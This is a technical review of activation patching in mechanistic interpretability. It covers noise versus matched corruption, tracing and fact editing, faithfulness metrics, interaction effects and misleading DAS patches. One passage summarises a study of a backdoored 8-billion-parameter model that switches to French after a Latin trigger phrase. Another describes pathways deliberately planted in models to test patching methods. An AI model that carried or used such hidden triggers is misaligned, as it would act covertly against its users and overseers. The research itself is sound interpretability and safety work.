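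Replacing the subject also introduces a particular rival answer, which noise doesn't. Given "The Colosseum is in", a model will probably predict "Rome", so a component restored from the Eiffel Tower run has to overcome that prediction as well as promote "Paris". This could make the same component look weaker under replacement than under noise.

Noise can also disrupt components that do the same job for both subjects, and a matched prompt can't reveal those components. The Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple, for example, are both landmarks. If middle MLP layers do some of the same work for every landmark, their effect will be smaller when the subject is replaced than when noise is added, even if noise doesn't exaggerate it. Comparing the two methods therefore can't show whether noise exaggerates the peak.

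Zhang and Nanda think noise could conceivably produce illusions, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. Noise also doesn't always give the higher peak. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction, while the two methods nearly matched for multiplication.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor, a hidden rule from its training that makes it switch from English to French after a certain nine-token Latin phrase. In most of their experiments they replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise. They then repeated the main measurements using the embeddings of random common words such as "the" and "of", a corruption somewhere between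 noise and a matched prompt.

When Kulumba and colleagues restored the hidden state at the last position, corrupting with noise and corrupting with common words gave results within about three percentage points of each other at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, the patch restored 1% of the effect under noise but 47% with common words. They explain that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the earlier positions of the phrase, which noise makes unusable. Noise also made the model produce junk, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in six of ten test cases. Their account of how the backdoor works held up under both methods, so the choice of corruption here mattered mainly for measurements in early layers.

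### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also used their traces to choose where to change a fact. Their method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. It works well, which might seem to confirm that the traces show where the model stores the fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts in GPT-J to test whether edits work better at layers with larger tracing effects, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points.

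ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer from a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

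Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. They don't conclude that the traces are wrong. Many layers might be able to store a given fact even if only some of them do, which fits the original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable.

### Noise in recent research

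Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but noise is still common in 2026, particularly in work on changing the knowledge stored in models. *KUDA* (2026) uses the three runs of causal tracing to locate knowledge that a model should unlearn. In separate experiments, *PRISM Edit* (2026), which deals with facts that change over time, adds noise to the subject and to the words that give the date. In both models it tested, the information about time took effect in earlier layers than the information about the subject.

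*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The effects peak in the same place as in ordinary language models, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, but the peaks are weaker and more spread out. The researchers chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly, because the best layers only partly overlapped with those that tracing identified.

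Noise can also cover longer stretches of text. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how models respond to an analyst's claims. It adds noise to the analyst's whole presentation, then restores different parts of the prompt and measures how the model's numerical estimate changes.

The same choice of corruption arises with images. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted the images given to six models that process both pictures and text, using either noise or blur. They tested whether the image patches with the largest causal effects were the ones that showed the object in question. Mostly they were not, and the correlation between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object was below 0.1 in every model with either corruption.

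Effect sizes were less stable. The largest effect averaged 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur in Qwen-2.5, but 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur in LLaVA-1.5. Some of the difference may be chance, since the noise results had a standard deviation of about 0.4 across runs in both models.

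## Judging what a patching result shows

Researchers disagree about what a patching result means, even when both prompts are ordinary text. They dispute whether the corruption partly defines the task, whether different circuits imply different mechanisms, and whether a patch can produce the right answer through a pathway the model never normally uses.

### Does the corruption define the task?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the whole model when they ablate everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test:

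| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons and others |
| What to ablate | A component's whole output (a node), what it passes to one later component (an edge), or a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | A value from another prompt (resampling), an average, zero, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or specific ones |
| Direction | Corrupting the clean run, or restoring the corrupted one |
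| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues defined the indirect object circuit by its edges but got their score of 87% by ablating nodes. Ablating an edge isolates one route between two components, as path patching does. They used average values and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were much higher, with a median well over 100% at specific token positions. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position instead of only the specified ones also lowered the scores.

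A score over 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it isn't better than a score of 100%. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because edge ablation at specific positions is the test that best matches the original hypothesis.

Scores also depend on how researchers average them. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gives much higher scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The first method gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, which is 137.5%. The real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands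 of percent.

Whether an edge appears to belong to a circuit can depend on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a model built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the true algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs the tokens' positions, which it gets through an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this edge (replacing its value with the one from another prompt) changes nothing, and the edge seems not to belong to the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so by that test the edge does belong.

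Earlier researchers graded three automatic search methods based on resampling, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the resampling circuit, all three scored perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score describes the circuit and the method together. This is convincing for the choice of replacement value, because zero ablation tests what the model needs to output a name at all, while averages over similar sentences test what it needs to choose the right name. It is less convincing for the order of averaging, which changes the score without changing the task. Some choices also have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues themselves say that researchers should test a circuit defined by edges by ablating edges.

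Zhang and Nanda's advice to prefer matched prompts over noise still holds, because disrupting the model's mechanisms would be a problem whatever the task. But it doesn't determine which matched prompt to use, and two good ones can define different tasks.

### Close pairs and interaction effects

The choice between noising and denoising matters more for some pairs of prompts than for others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, attribute the gap between the two to interaction effects, which arise when a component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. They define the interaction using the outputs of four runs:

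interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

This equals the noising effect (clean − noised) minus the denoising effect (denoised − corrupted). For input A of the AND gate described earlier, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the OR gate, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × maximum curvature

Here δM is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δB is the same difference for everything that bypasses the component. The curvature measures how far the later computation is from linear. Using more similar prompts usually makes both differences smaller. If both halve and the curvature stays the same, the limit falls to a quarter of its previous value.

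To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical.

| Task and corruption | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
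| Greater-than (the task of completing a year) | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | 0.509 |

In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for three new names was only 0.15. The limit also helps explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun in their study of attention heads, found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

There is good reason to choose close pairs, but they can hide part of a mechanism. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, none of the four Induction Heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranked second when the corrupted prompt used three new names instead. The difference is probably because a name still repeats after the swap.

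When the corrupted prompt uses three new names, noising and denoising miss different things. Name Mover Head 9.9 had the largest denoising effect, at 2.575, but a noising effect of only 0.294, ranking twelfth. Noising placed all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads in the top 26, while denoising found only one of them. A researcher who needs a distant pair should therefore run both.

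Interactions between groups of heads affect faithfulness too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with values from prompts with three new names, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, it fell by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been ablated. A faithfulness test measures only the first effect, because it leaves the circuit intact.

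### Different circuits for the same computation

The circuit a search finds can also depend on the choice of clean prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences reflect different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the model should predict "D" after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "A B C" with random tokens.

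They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a control condition that sampled words by their natural frequency. They ran an automatic search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes an edge if replacing its value with the one from the corrupted run barely changes the output.

In the table below, overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. "Band-specific" edges appear in only one of the five conditions.

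| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions | Benefit of band-specific edges that carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In the largest model, circuits for different bands share just over a third of their edges, but circuits from repeated searches on the same band share only slightly more. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that rare and common words use separate mechanisms. The band-specific edges also helped almost as much on other bands as on their own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. Bayat Makou and colleagues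 conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable sets of edges that carry out the same computation.

Source-level evaluation, which is common in this field, would have hidden this. It keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If the circuit contains only the edge from head A to head B, a source-level test keeps A's connections to all later components, while an edge-level test keeps only the connection to B. The edges found in all five conditions gave an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 in source-level tests, but only 0.12 to 0.62 in edge-level tests. Because the shared edges can look nearly complete at source level, a researcher would have little reason to look for the missing edges, and wouldn't discover that many different edges can fill the gap.

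Band-specific edges helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resampling, because the advantage disappeared with zero ablation and wasn't significant with mean ablation. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for the larger models, whose accuracy was close to chance under that method. As a more reassuring control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference in six models where ablations had already shown that the rules used different components. They didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components.

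Structural differences between circuits are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms until someone has tested each circuit on the other's inputs.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A patch can combine two natural internal states into one that no ordinary prompt would produce. Suppose a state has two coordinates, and all natural states for one kind of input lie within a distance of 1 from some centre. Relative to that centre, one run's state is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from the first run into the second produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that trying every pair of natural states must eventually produce a state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box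 aligned with the coordinates.

Copying a whole state avoids this problem at the patched location, because the model reached that state in the other run. That state may still be unusual in combination with the activations elsewhere. But most of the alarming results below come from patches that change only part of an activation, along a direction an optimiser chose for its effect on the output.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods for editing or reconstructing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because the change is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the output can then seem to confirm a false explanation.

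Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already built an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

Consider a patch from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), into an input of 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1). Copying the first two values in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. The researcher could instead patch only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works by making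 the second value nonzero, which never happens in an ordinary run, even though the result looks as if the patch has found where the network stores its input.

Makelov and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Their prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, like the clean prompt and corruption (c) in the indirect object example, so a badly matched pair didn't cause it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

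| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without the part in the output weights' null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The null space of a set of weights contains the changes that those weights cancel out completely. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the null-space part was removed, as expected if the patch worked like the one in the toy network. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues also suggest that editing a fact can activate a dormant pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little.

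In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as "facts about how networks work". They also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit often spreads one signal over several components, so a component that shifts half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against a separate experiment on factual recall, in which each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and so probably overfitted.

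Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test rejects even the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees is the right one. They calculate that, with the null-space part of its direction removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining direction shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires rescaling it to length one. The output is then 5 and the third value passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the third value from the misleading direction in this network.

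Much of the disagreement is about what a patch is for. A direction that switches on a dormant value may help control a model, but it doesn't explain how the model answers ordinary prompts.

### Planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful patches worked through the wrong mechanism. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but can activate when a patch pushes the model into an unusual state. If a successful patch stops working when the pathways are turned off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

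In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance between a patched state and natural ones was a poor guide to whether the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more unusual than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Two common measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, and no higher than 0.62 on any task. The misleading patches were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

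Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this measure in a library for studying reward models, the models that score outputs during training. The library flags a patch as pernicious if it lands far from natural states and has a large effect. Successful patches have large effects anyway, so whether the library flags them depends mostly on the distance.

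Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

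Optimisation makes the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen called a success suspicious if out-of-range activity in later neurons contributed more than a typical margin between the two answers. No successful full-activation patch was suspicious in any model. When ordinary DAS and other standard interventions are included, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia were suspicious.

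The exception was a restricted form of DAS, which Liu and Chen barred from using the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the directions in which activations vary most. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement were suspicious when they excluded one or four of the highest-variance directions. All of these came from patches at the final token, where full-activation patches produced no suspicious successes. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

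The low figures don't rule out that full-activation patches rely on unnatural combinations of ordinary values, because this test can miss them. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their values was unnatural.
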